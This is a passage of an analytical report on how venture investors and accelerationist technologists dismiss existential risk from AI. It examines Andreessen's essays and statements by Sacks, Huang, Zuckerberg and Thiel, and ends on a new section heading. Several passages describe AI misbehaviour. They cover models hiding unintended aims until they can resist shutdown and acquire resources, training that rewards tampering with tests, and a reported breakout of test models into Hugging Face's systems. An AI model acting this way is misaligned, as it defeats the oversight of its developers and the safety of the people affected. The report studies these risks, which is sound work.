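# How venture investors and accelerationist technologists dismiss existential risk from AI

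## Who makes these claims, and the terms of the dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about it for years, and since 2023 it has also divided the technology industry. Several of the industry's best-known investors and executives hold that the danger is imaginary, exaggerated, or already under control, and that governments would do more damage by slowing AI than by leaving it alone. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose deliberate slowing. They dismissively call someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe a "doomer".

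The people who warn of the risk argue that AI systems keep getting more capable and that nothing obvious will stop them at the human level. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass us. Those who warn of the risk add that engineers don't write out a system's aims but train it until it behaves well on the tests they have, and a system could pass those tests while pursuing something its makers never intended. People can notice and correct the fault while they are more capable than the system. They may not be able to once it surpasses them, because almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, gains money and computing power, and keeps people from changing the aim. The argument doesn't require the system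 to be malicious or conscious. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This estimate is his personal judgement and is not based on an experiment.

### The speakers

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. Andreessen was already famous for co-writing Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founding Netscape. According to Spider's Web, a Polish technology site, he now also sits on the US president's science and technology council, a Pentagon advisory body and, since July 2026, a Federal Reserve working group. Martin Casado, a computer scientist who sold a networking company to VMware in 2012, is a general partner at the same firm and leads its investments in infrastructure software.

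David Sacks co-founded another venture firm, Craft Ventures, and is a host of the *All-In* podcast. His role depends on the date of the statement. He was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar" from early 2025 until he stepped down in March 2026, as the partisan site Freedom Bunker notes in *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). CBS News still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI" in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026). Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture firm Founders Fund.

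These five men are all venture investors. A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and rich families commit money to a fund for about ten years, and the firm's partners use it to buy shares in young companies. The partners collect a yearly fee, commonly around 2 per cent of the fund, however the companies perform. When the fund sells its shares, the outside investors get their money back first, and the partners then keep part of the profit, commonly about 20 per cent, which is called carried interest.

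Most young companies fail, so the profit comes from very few of them. Suppose a fund puts $1 billion into fifty companies, $20 million each. Forty go bust, nine return exactly what the fund paid, and one grows a hundredfold. Leaving fees aside, the fund ends with $2.18 billion, and the partners' carried interest on the $1.18 billion profit comes to $236 million. Take away the one big winner and the fund has lost more than four-fifths of its money. (I have made up the figures, but the lopsided shape is typical of the business.)

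A partner in a venture fund can lose no more than the stake in any one company, while the possible gain has no ceiling. Partners therefore have a reason to look for the rare company that becomes enormous, and to dislike any rule that might keep it from growing that large. Harm to the whole world does not show up in the fund's accounts unless somebody makes the company pay for it.

The two executives have different commercial interests in AI. Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that developers use to train many of the most advanced AI models. Nvidia depends little on which developer wins, as long as developers keep buying its chips. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook and trains its own AI models, called Muse. Meta competes directly with the developers whose chiefs have asked for slower AI development.

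Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google. Under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", he helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that defends faster technological growth partly with an argument from physics. The earliest known mention of the movement is in a newsletter that he and three other pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. Verdon also founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI, but this report includes him mainly for his writing.

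### Four positions that people run together

These men all dismiss existential risk from AI, but they make at least four different claims, and evidence that would refute one may not affect another.

The boldest claim is that the risk is zero, and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang comes closest to making it. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, quotes him as giving AI doomsday "a 0% chance". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) ties his confidence to a narrower claim, that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030. Many people who worry about AI would agree with that, or nearly agree. Existential risk has no deadline and includes outcomes that leave survivors, so a zero chance of extinction in the next few years is little evidence of how large the overall risk is.

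An estimate of the chance of doom can depend heavily on how someone defines doom. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who once had "e/acc" in his online profile, debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He also gave a 5 per cent chance that silicon will have replaced every human body by then, which many people would call human extinction. He argues that AI is a game with many players, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. That is a reason to expect competition among AI systems, but not obviously a reason to expect people to stay in charge of them.

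Zero is also very hard to defend. According to Geo News, Hinton replied to Huang that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before. That objection also applies to Hinton's own estimate of 10 per cent, but his case would still hold if the true figure were 3 per cent. Huang's estimate of zero requires near-certainty that the argument for the risk fails somewhere.

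A more modest claim, which Sacks has often seemed to make, is that the risk is small, or at least much smaller than the headlines suggest. In May 2025, while in office, he called loss of control over a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) a legitimate worry but said people were hyping it beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). By September 2026, he was telling CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic".

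Some people outside this group of investors hold versions of the same view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI already does harm and that many of its risks are real. The economist Noah Smith, in another of Shapira's debates, put the chance of doom at 0.1 per cent.

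If doom means that everyone dies, a number like Smith's 0.1 per cent works out at about eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, before counting future generations. No regulator would license an airliner with the same chance of crashing on each flight. Someone who calls the risk "small" therefore still has to say what it would take to reduce it, and I suspect a large part of the appeal of saying "zero" is that it avoids this question.

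Zuckerberg argues instead that the risk is manageable and that companies have good reasons to manage it. In a post covered by Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he says that customers will not want agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser) that ignore their instructions, and that companies face liability when their systems cause harm. He points out that Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait, and he favours independent evaluators. According to Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*, he also writes that the challenges of superintelligence will probably be greater than any in our lifetimes, though he objects to all the talk of doom.

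These incentives probably work quite well for ordinary faults, but they look weaker for the case that worries Hinton. Customers can drop an agent that visibly misbehaves, but they would have no reason to drop one that behaves well until it is too late to correct it. Plaintiffs cannot collect more in damages than the company is worth, and nobody could sue if humanity were extinct. Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, seems more worried than Zuckerberg. In November 2026 Wang warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and, as Common Dreams reports, he thought a good outcome would likely require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

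The last position grants that the danger may be real but holds that slowing down is worse. One version counts the lives that delayed medicines would have saved. Sacks prefers to argue that China would win the race and that a federal body with power over new models would lead to a surveillance and censorship state. Thiel's version is theological. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he posed the question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", where the Antichrist stands for a one-world state with the power to stop science. This account comes from a hostile essay, The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, but the quoted dilemma makes little sense unless Armageddon is a real possibility. Thiel's view therefore differs from Huang's, even though they would oppose many of the same laws. Someone could accept Hinton's 10 per cent and still agree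 with Thiel about world government, so evidence for the risk cannot settle whether this position is right without a comparison between that risk and the dangers of trying to prevent it.

Speakers move among these claims, sometimes within one interview. Huang, who gives doomsday no chance, has also said that AI is "completely in our control" and that better containment and monitoring could have prevented the security incidents so far, as Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated* reports. Read charitably, he is separating extinction from hacking and thinks only hacking needs managing. Sacks is harder to place, because he has voiced a fear that a doomer could share. In a clip that circulated in December 2026, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, he said his biggest worry was that a company might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species,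 free to reject human instructions. The usual e/acc view is that the risk is negligible, and that if it weren't, free markets would handle it better than governments. These two claims are consistent, so a critic who refutes the first still has to answer the second.

These men are not a fair sample of people with money in technology, either. Wealthy people who expect great things from AI are on both sides of the dispute. Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and helped to found two organisations that study or campaign against existential risk. Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, publicly called for a slower AI race in 2023 and then chaired the UK government's taskforce on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Bill Gates has warned that AI could kill a billion people, and Sacks attacked him for it, according to the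 headline of Terzo (2026), *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*. Investors have also put very large sums into Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the most outspoken of those who warn about the risk.

### Timeline

- June 2023: Andreessen publishes the essay "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he calls the fear of AI a moral panic, a sociologist's term for public alarm out of proportion to the threat.
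- October 2023: He follows it with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,200 words long, on his firm's website.
- December 2023: *Forbes* identifies Verdon as the man behind the Beff Jezos account.
- December 2024: Donald Trump, then president-elect, names Sacks as his AI and crypto czar.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches as a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It has $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz, and it aims to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*.
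- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to "pace the frontier". Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown. Huang's view is that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", a remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections. Candidates who want stricter oversight of AI take several key congressional races, though most of those whom Leading the Future backed win too, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports.
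- 23 November 2026: Nvidia's board votes unanimously to bring Huang back as chief executive, president and director, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. He had resigned less than two weeks earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*.

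## What the investors and executives have said, 2023 to 2026

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) is the fullest written case for dismissing the risk. Andreessen published the essay of nearly 7,000 words on his firm's website on 6 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. He told an interviewer that month that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay contains many of the arguments that other investors use today.

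Andreessen begins by defining AI as mathematics and software that teach computers to understand and generate knowledge in ways similar to people's. He calls it a program like any other, which takes input, processes it and produces output, and which people own and control. He adds that it is not killer software that springs to life and murders the human race, as in the movies. He therefore includes human control in his definition before considering any argument about losing it. Someone who fears losing control could accept what he says about mathematics and programs and still ask how long people will stay in control.

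Andreessen then argues that because intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to parenting, a technology that adds to human intelligence will improve all of it further. He promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", every scientist an assistant, and every military commander an adviser that will make wars less deadly by improving the commander's decisions. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of the essay, objects that Andreessen describes AI in incompatible ways, calling it infinitely patient and compassionate when he lists its benefits but merely code when someone asks whether it could do harm. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" is shorthand for how the program behaves, but by the same reasoning a program could behave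 destructively without malice.

Andreessen attributes the fear of AI to moral panic, which he says every important new technology has set off, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet. He relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about new inventions. He grants that many technologies have had bad effects and that a panic may grow out of a legitimate concern, but he objects that panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. Whether the concern about AI is inflated depends on how large the danger really is, which the rest of the essay has to establish.

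Andreessen first sorts the people who want regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition, when devout reformers wanted to ban alcohol and criminals made fortunes selling it illegally. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out new competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a US banking law that politicians promoted as a fix for banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger. He then admits that questioning people's motives isn't enough and promises to judge their arguments on the merits.

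Andreessen answers the argument about extinction in only a few paragraphs. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Philosophers use that term for treating something as a kind of thing it isn't, as in asking how much the number seven weighs. Andreessen argues that animals and people fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, and that AI has no such history. He describes AI as mathematics and code, running on computers that people built, and says it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He concludes that it has no wants or goals and so can't decide to kill anyone.

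If this is right, there is zero chance that an AI will decide on its own to turn on humanity, however capable it becomes, because it will still be a program. No other argument in the essay supports so strong a conclusion. But the argument only works if nothing except evolution can give a thing goals, and Andreessen gives no reason to believe that. He doesn't discuss how engineers train AI systems, the process that people who warn of the risk think would produce those goals.

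His second objection, which doesn't depend on the first, is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Those are good questions, and in 2023 the people he was criticising had few clear answers. But the questions support a weaker conclusion than his toaster comparison does. A prediction that nobody can yet test may still be true, and the claim that no AI will ever develop motives of its own is just as hard to test.

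Andreessen then returns to motives. He suggests that some of the scientists who built AI exaggerate its dangers to advertise the importance of their own work, and that a whole profession of safety experts earns its living by warning of doom. He also thinks AI risk has become a cult. He takes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will soon transform society, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The transformation becomes the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that could change the world become AI bans and airstrikes on data centres. The description fits loosely in one place, where it mentions a coming "disaster or battle" and Andreessen has to insert both the AI apocalypse and its prevention. Millenarian movements usually look forward to what follows the upheaval, whereas the people he is describing want to prevent it.

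The mention of airstrikes refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for more than two decades and argued in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Jacobs complains that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical, when he is about as extreme as critics of AI get. Although Jacobs shares Andreessen's conclusion and sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, he finds no real answer to the question in the talk of cults.

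The middle of the essay deals with lesser fears. Andreessen argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new things, which other people will be needed to make. He dismisses the worry about inequality because sellers of a technology get rich by selling it to everyone. He also attacks "AI alignment", which usually means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. He treats it almost entirely as a dispute about censorship, over who decides what an AI may say. In that passage he predicts that AI will very likely become "the control layer for everything in the world", and that how it operates may matter more than anything ever has, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a toaster.

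He then grants one of the risks, saying there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. But he argues that a ban wouldn't help, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and published code, and enforcing a ban would take something like a world government that monitors every computer. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so he says governments should try to prevent them and prosecute any they fail to stop. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, since the capabilities that make it dangerous when misused would make it powerful for them too.

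Andreessen never says how bad such misuse could get. The threat of prosecution does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to survive the crime, and an engineered disease could kill enormous numbers of people even if no AI has goals of its own. His case for calm therefore depends on defence keeping up with attack. That may well happen in computer security, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days. It is less clear with a pathogen, because defenders have to make a vaccine and give it to billions of people.

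The last risk he discusses, and the one he calls the greatest, is that China wins global dominance in AI. He says the Chinese government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. His answer is a line from Ronald Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He wants large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, with no barriers to open-source AI, which anyone may use and modify. He also wants governments to take a substantial role, working with companies on defence and Western dominance, provided they don't slow development.

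Andreessen takes three of the four positions in one essay. He puts the risk of a rogue AI at zero, calls misuse manageable, and thinks that slowing down would be worse because of China. These positions are consistent because they concern different dangers, but the "category error" argument, which people quote most, applies only to the first. The following month he said on a podcast that AI could lead either to a paradise without labour or to an authoritarian hellscape, as Fortune (2023) reported. If an authoritarian state used AI to take over the world and never lost control, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. So Andreessen seems to believe that AI poses at least one existential risk, through how people might use it.

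### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Four months after the essay, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which contains much less argument and reads like a creed, with many sentences opening "We believe". He says growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth, and he warns that a society that stops growing sinks into infighting and collapse. He considers free markets the best way to steer technology. He calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land, and defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technological development to keep that machine running forever.

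Andreessen considers AI a universal problem solver. He says it could save people from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and that medicine today is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could do together. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented had it existed "a form of murder".

This is the harshest form of the fourth position. Andreessen doesn't estimate how many people a delay would kill or say how long a delay he has in mind. He says "any", which would include a company spending an extra month testing its own product. He also gives too little support for the word "murder". A regulator who delays a medicine to check it may cause deaths and may be wrong to do so, but murder normally requires an intention to kill. And if people are to blame for deaths they could have foreseen, someone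 who rushes out a dangerous system is to blame in the same way.

The manifesto mostly expresses confidence about safety. Andreessen believes that people will always be the "masters of technology", but gives no reason. He comes closest to an argument when he says that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. His examples are good: the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, heating for cold. But in each case enough people survived the problem to work on a solution, and nobody would survive extinction to do the same. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create and the rest goes to society. If that holds for AI, the public has far more to gain than investors do, but also far more to lose if things go badly, because a fund can lose only the money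 it invested.

He does name existential risk, in a list of enemies that he says are bad ideas, not bad people. In a passage that 404 Media quotes, he says they belong to a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation under names such as "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. In June he had at least asked the people who warn about AI for a testable hypothesis. By October he had put their central concept on the same list as corporate social responsibility, without replying to anything they had said.

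Andreessen is optimistic about AI without doubting its power. Accelerationists and those who want a pause both believe that AI is vastly powerful and will decide the fate of civilisation, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out, while a third camp, many of them academics, dismissed both views as hype. Andreessen also hopes for a much larger human population. In a passage that Jones (2023) quotes in Fortune, he says it could easily reach 50 billion and then spread to other planets. Philosophers who worry about extinction often start from the same hope, because the more people there might one day be, the more would be lost in an extinction.

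### From the manifesto to 2026

Andreessen's partners have mostly stood behind these two texts. Casado discussed the essay with him on the podcast of their firm, a16z, in June 2023. When the firm later rereleased the recording, it called fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced" in the notes (a16z, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, 2023). Horowitz joined Andreessen that October to answer listeners' questions about the manifesto, and the firm aired the conversation again on 1 January 2026. In its summary of Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), the firm presents the manifesto as an answer to pessimism about technology in general, and promises growth, abundance and a better quality of life. The rereleases add no new argument, but they suggest that the firm still stands by what it said in 2023.

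Andreessen went on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026 and complained that the AI industry was terrible at selling its technology to the public. Rogan invited him to sell it. According to an unfriendly profile in the Polish outlet Spider's Web, he stammered, then told a story about Isaac Newton's twenty-year search for the secret of alchemy and called AI a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought. He had used the same image in the manifesto nearly three years earlier. Spider's Web criticized him for giving no example of anything AI would help a listener do, though a clumsy half-minute proves little about his views. He doesn't seem to have replied in public to the calls for a slowdown that September.

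Andreessen had warned in the 2023 essay that only a world government watching every computer could enforce a ban on AI. Thiel had meanwhile given this argument a religious form, in which the Antichrist is a world government of much the same kind. Both men fear such a government more than they fear AI, though Thiel also takes the risks of AI seriously.

### Sacks

Sacks has said more about the risk since 2025 than any of the other investors, and his position has changed the most. In May 2025, as Trump's AI czar, he called loss of control a legitimate worry that people were exaggerating. In June 2026, after leaving that job, he said on the television programme *Kudlow* that there was "almost like a moral panic" around AI, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He compared AI to climate change, which he described as another supposedly imminent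 catastrophe that people use to justify government intervention, with "very little evidence to support it".

He justified hurrying by saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it set up "an FDA for AI". The FDA is the US agency that must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. He also said he was open to evidence and that the government should act if there was a real problem.

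In the same interview, Sacks described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" and accepted that some frontier models raise serious security concerns. He can believe this and still call the alarm a moral panic if, like Huang, he separates the risk of hacking from the risk of extinction. It is still a substantial concession, because Sacks was describing a model that an American company had already built, whereas Andreessen had said in 2023 that bad people would misuse AI at some point.

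By September the alarm had grown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Amodei published his plan for slowing down four days later, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, told CBS News that this was becoming a panic and that politicians had an incentive to feed it in an election season. He said the risks "can be managed" and that this was up to the companies, which should make their products safe or step aside for someone who could. His message to Amodei was, "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

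In a post covered by Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own development if their unreleased models were genuinely dangerous, but shouldn't use the slowdown to ask regulators for special treatment. "You guys are the frontier," he told them, so if they didn't want anyone to build superintelligence, they could start by agreeing not to build it themselves.

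Sacks has come closer than any of the others to endorsing a slowdown. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about who should have to slow down. A company that stops alone loses its customers and best engineers to whoever carries on, and the danger remains. That is why many in the labs want governments or outside institutions to restrain the whole field, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes. Sacks thinks a company that believes its own warnings should stop even if others don't. That is a fair test of the company's sincerity, but it works as a safety policy only if the company that takes over is more careful.

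His advice is also hard to reconcile with what he says about China. He told CBS News that if American developers paused, the Chinese would race ahead. If Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, as he says, the United States would lose most of its lead if they took his advice. He might answer that other American companies would fill the gap, or he may not expect Anthropic and OpenAI to stop.

In December 2026 he made his remark about a superintelligence trained to see itself as a new species. Over eighteen months his account of the danger had become much more specific, but his view of what the government should do about it had barely changed.

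### Huang

Huang and Amodei both spoke at Dreamforce, a conference in San Francisco, on 15 September 2026. Amodei compared AI developers to carmakers, who he said should all stop and check their own brakes when a rival's fail, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report. Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

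Antena 3 reports that he wanted companies to hold back their products until they were certain the products were safe, instead of begging the US government to step in. He saw no need for new regulation. His view is more cautious than the slogan suggests, and it breaks the rule in Andreessen's manifesto, since a company that holds back a useful product is also decelerating AI.

Waiting to release a product protects customers, but it does less about dangers that arise before there is a product. In the summer's most serious incident, as ETV Bharat recounts, OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke out of a closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. A company could follow Huang's advice and still have that happen. To cover such cases, he would need to add that developers should also slow down or tighten their testing,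 which would bring him quite close to Amodei's comparison with the brakes.

### Reasons and numbers

The table sorts the main statements by the position each supports. Some speakers appear more than once because they hold different views about different dangers.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Position | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | AI cannot decide to kill humanity | Risk is zero | It isn't alive, and evolution gave it no goals |
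| Andreessen, June 2023 | Bad people will misuse AI | Manageable | Existing laws, and AI for defence |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | Losing to China is the greatest risk | Slowing is worse | China would spread authoritarian control |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Any deceleration costs lives | Slowing is worse | AI could prevent many deaths |
| Thiel, autumn 2025 | A one-world state is the great danger | Slowing is worse | It would have the power to stop science |
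| Sacks, June 2026 | The alarm is close to a moral panic | Risk is small | Little evidence of imminent catastrophe |
| Sacks, September 2026 | Companies must make AI safe or step aside | Manageable, and slowing is worse | Safety is their job, and China won't stop |
| Huang, 2026 | Doomsday has a 0 per cent chance | Risk is zero | People are completely in control of AI |
| Huang, September 2026 | Run fast, without new regulation | Manageable | Companies can hold back unsafe products |
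| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | Companies can regulate themselves | Manageable | Customers and liability punish bad behaviour |

Only Huang's entry includes a probability. People who warn about the risk give numbers more often. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 post quoted by Axios that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Both his figure and Huang's are personal judgements, and neither man showed a calculation. Still, other people can argue with a number. When Sacks calls the alarm a panic, he could mean that the true risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and those would call for very different policies.

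Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. Andreessen's charge of a category error is a claim about what kind of thing AI is, so an experiment can bear on it only if people first agree on what having a goal would look like. Sacks's claim that there is very little evidence is empirical, and new evidence could refute it. But in the remarks that Fox Business reported, he didn't say what evidence would persuade him.

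Amodei has since made a claim closer to the testable hypothesis that Andreessen asked for in 2023. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said he worried that, within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, according to ETV Bharat. He hedged with "could", and taking over the internet is far short of extinction, but he named a specific capability and a timeframe. If no system comes close to that capability by September 2027, Andreessen will be able to cite the claim as a failed forecast.

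## "Just math": whether a program can have aims

Andreessen bases his claim that AI can't want anything on the idea that AI is just code, which he has held since 2023. According to Fortune, he said in June 2023 that AI may be the most powerful technology ever but is still only a "technical development" that responds to prompts. In the podcast *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss "why AI is best understood as code", as his firm described it.

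### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI is mathematics and code, running on computers that people built.
2. Only living things that evolved have motives.
3. So AI has no motives and never will.
4. A thing without motives can't decide to kill anyone.
5. So AI will never decide to kill humanity.

Andreessen never quite states the premise about evolution, but his argument depends on it, because being made of mathematics and code doesn't by itself rule out having motives. People want things, even though their brains are made of cells that pass chemical and electrical signals and no single cell wants anything. Code may be different, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why, and evolution is the only reason Andreessen gives in the essay.

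Another venture firm, Point Nine, objected within a week or so. The firm invests in AI start-ups itself, and its *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees with everything Andreessen says about the benefits of AI. But the piece singles out his sentence that AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and jokes that it could win a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. It doesn't go through those assumptions one by one.

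The assumption about evolution is the easiest to test, because one counterexample is enough. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and never evolved. It runs on mathematics and code, yet it changes course to follow an aircraft. Andreessen could reply that the missile doesn't really want to hit the aircraft, and in one sense of "want" he would be right.

### Three meanings of "want"

People use the word "aim" for at least three things. The first is conscious desire, such as a thirsty person's felt wish for water. The second is a stored goal, where a system contains a description of some outcome and uses it to choose what to do. The third is reliable steering, behaviour that brings about the same outcome from many starting points and finds another route when something blocks the usual one.

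A chess engine has a stored goal and steers toward it, though hardly anyone thinks it feels anything while doing so. A typical engine works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead. It scores each position it reaches by how good it is for its side, then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. The goal is stored in the scoring rule, which puts checkmate above everything else. Engines now beat every grandmaster, and whatever defence you try against one, it usually traps your king.

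The engine will still beat you even if you refuse to say that it wants to win. An ordinary toaster, by contrast, doesn't steer toward a result. If the bread is frozen, it heats for the usual time and pops up a cold slice.

The argument for existential risk relies only on steering. If a very capable system steers towards an outcome that people stand in the way of, they are in danger whether or not the system feels anything. Andreessen's argument looks convincing only because the meaning of "motive" changes halfway through. If "motive" means conscious desire, the premise about evolution is at least respectable, because many philosophers doubt that software can feel, but the missile is then an example of a thing without motives that can kill people. If "motive" means steering, the chess engine is a counterexample to the premise about evolution.

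It is also hard to see a category error in saying that a program has aims. A category error produces nonsense, but "The engine is trying to win your queen" is a meaningful description of a chess game. It can be true or false on a given turn, and when it is true, it helps you choose your next move.

None of this makes AI dangerous. It only removes a supposed proof that AI can't be.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

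Andreessen also says that people control AI, which seems to follow from the fact that they built it. This argument is fairly convincing for an old-fashioned chess engine, because programmers wrote its scoring rule and can read it. The language models behind today's chatbots and agents are made differently.

A language model starts as billions of numbers set at random, in a program that takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next word. Engineers feed it a passage and hide the next word. If the passage is "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training program works out an error, usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 1.61. It then uses calculus to find which way to nudge each number to make the error smaller. After the nudge, "Paris" might get 0.25, which lowers the error to 1.39. The training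 program repeats this over trillions of words, without any engineer typing in a rule about France.

In the next stage of training, the model attempts tasks, a person or another program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the task is to write software that passes a set of tests, the model can score well by writing good software or by tampering with unprotected tests, and training reinforces whichever method earned the score.

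Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, compared this process to growing an organism. The comparison makes the premise about evolution look weaker still. Evolution doesn't write out behaviour either; it keeps the variants that do well. If that was enough to give animals goals, another process of trial and selection could presumably do the same. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, while training selects for predicting text and scoring well with a grader, so the goals may be very different.

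A model's aims may differ from what its engineers were selecting for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people still invented contraception. Similarly, engineers can't tell from a high training score what a model will aim for in situations that didn't come up in training.

Jacobs makes a simpler point in his notes on Andreessen's essay, where he questions Andreessen's claim that people control AI. His example is language models that generated fake court decisions and then text insisting they were real, which nobody had designed them to do. He also mentions a chatbot whose messages urged a journalist to leave his spouse, and predicts that Andreessen would explain this as a program processing text. Neither case shows a system steering towards anything, so Andreessen would have a point. But both show that a system's makers can fail to predict what it will do, which is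 already a problem for anyone who relies on them to control it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also replied to the essay. He argued that good intentions don't make a technology safe, since the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want a meltdown. He added that AI may become more powerful than any human. The second point matters more, because Chernobyl was an accident, whereas the people who warn about AI worry that a capable system might look for ways to keep its operators from shutting it down.

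### Why different goals can call for the same means

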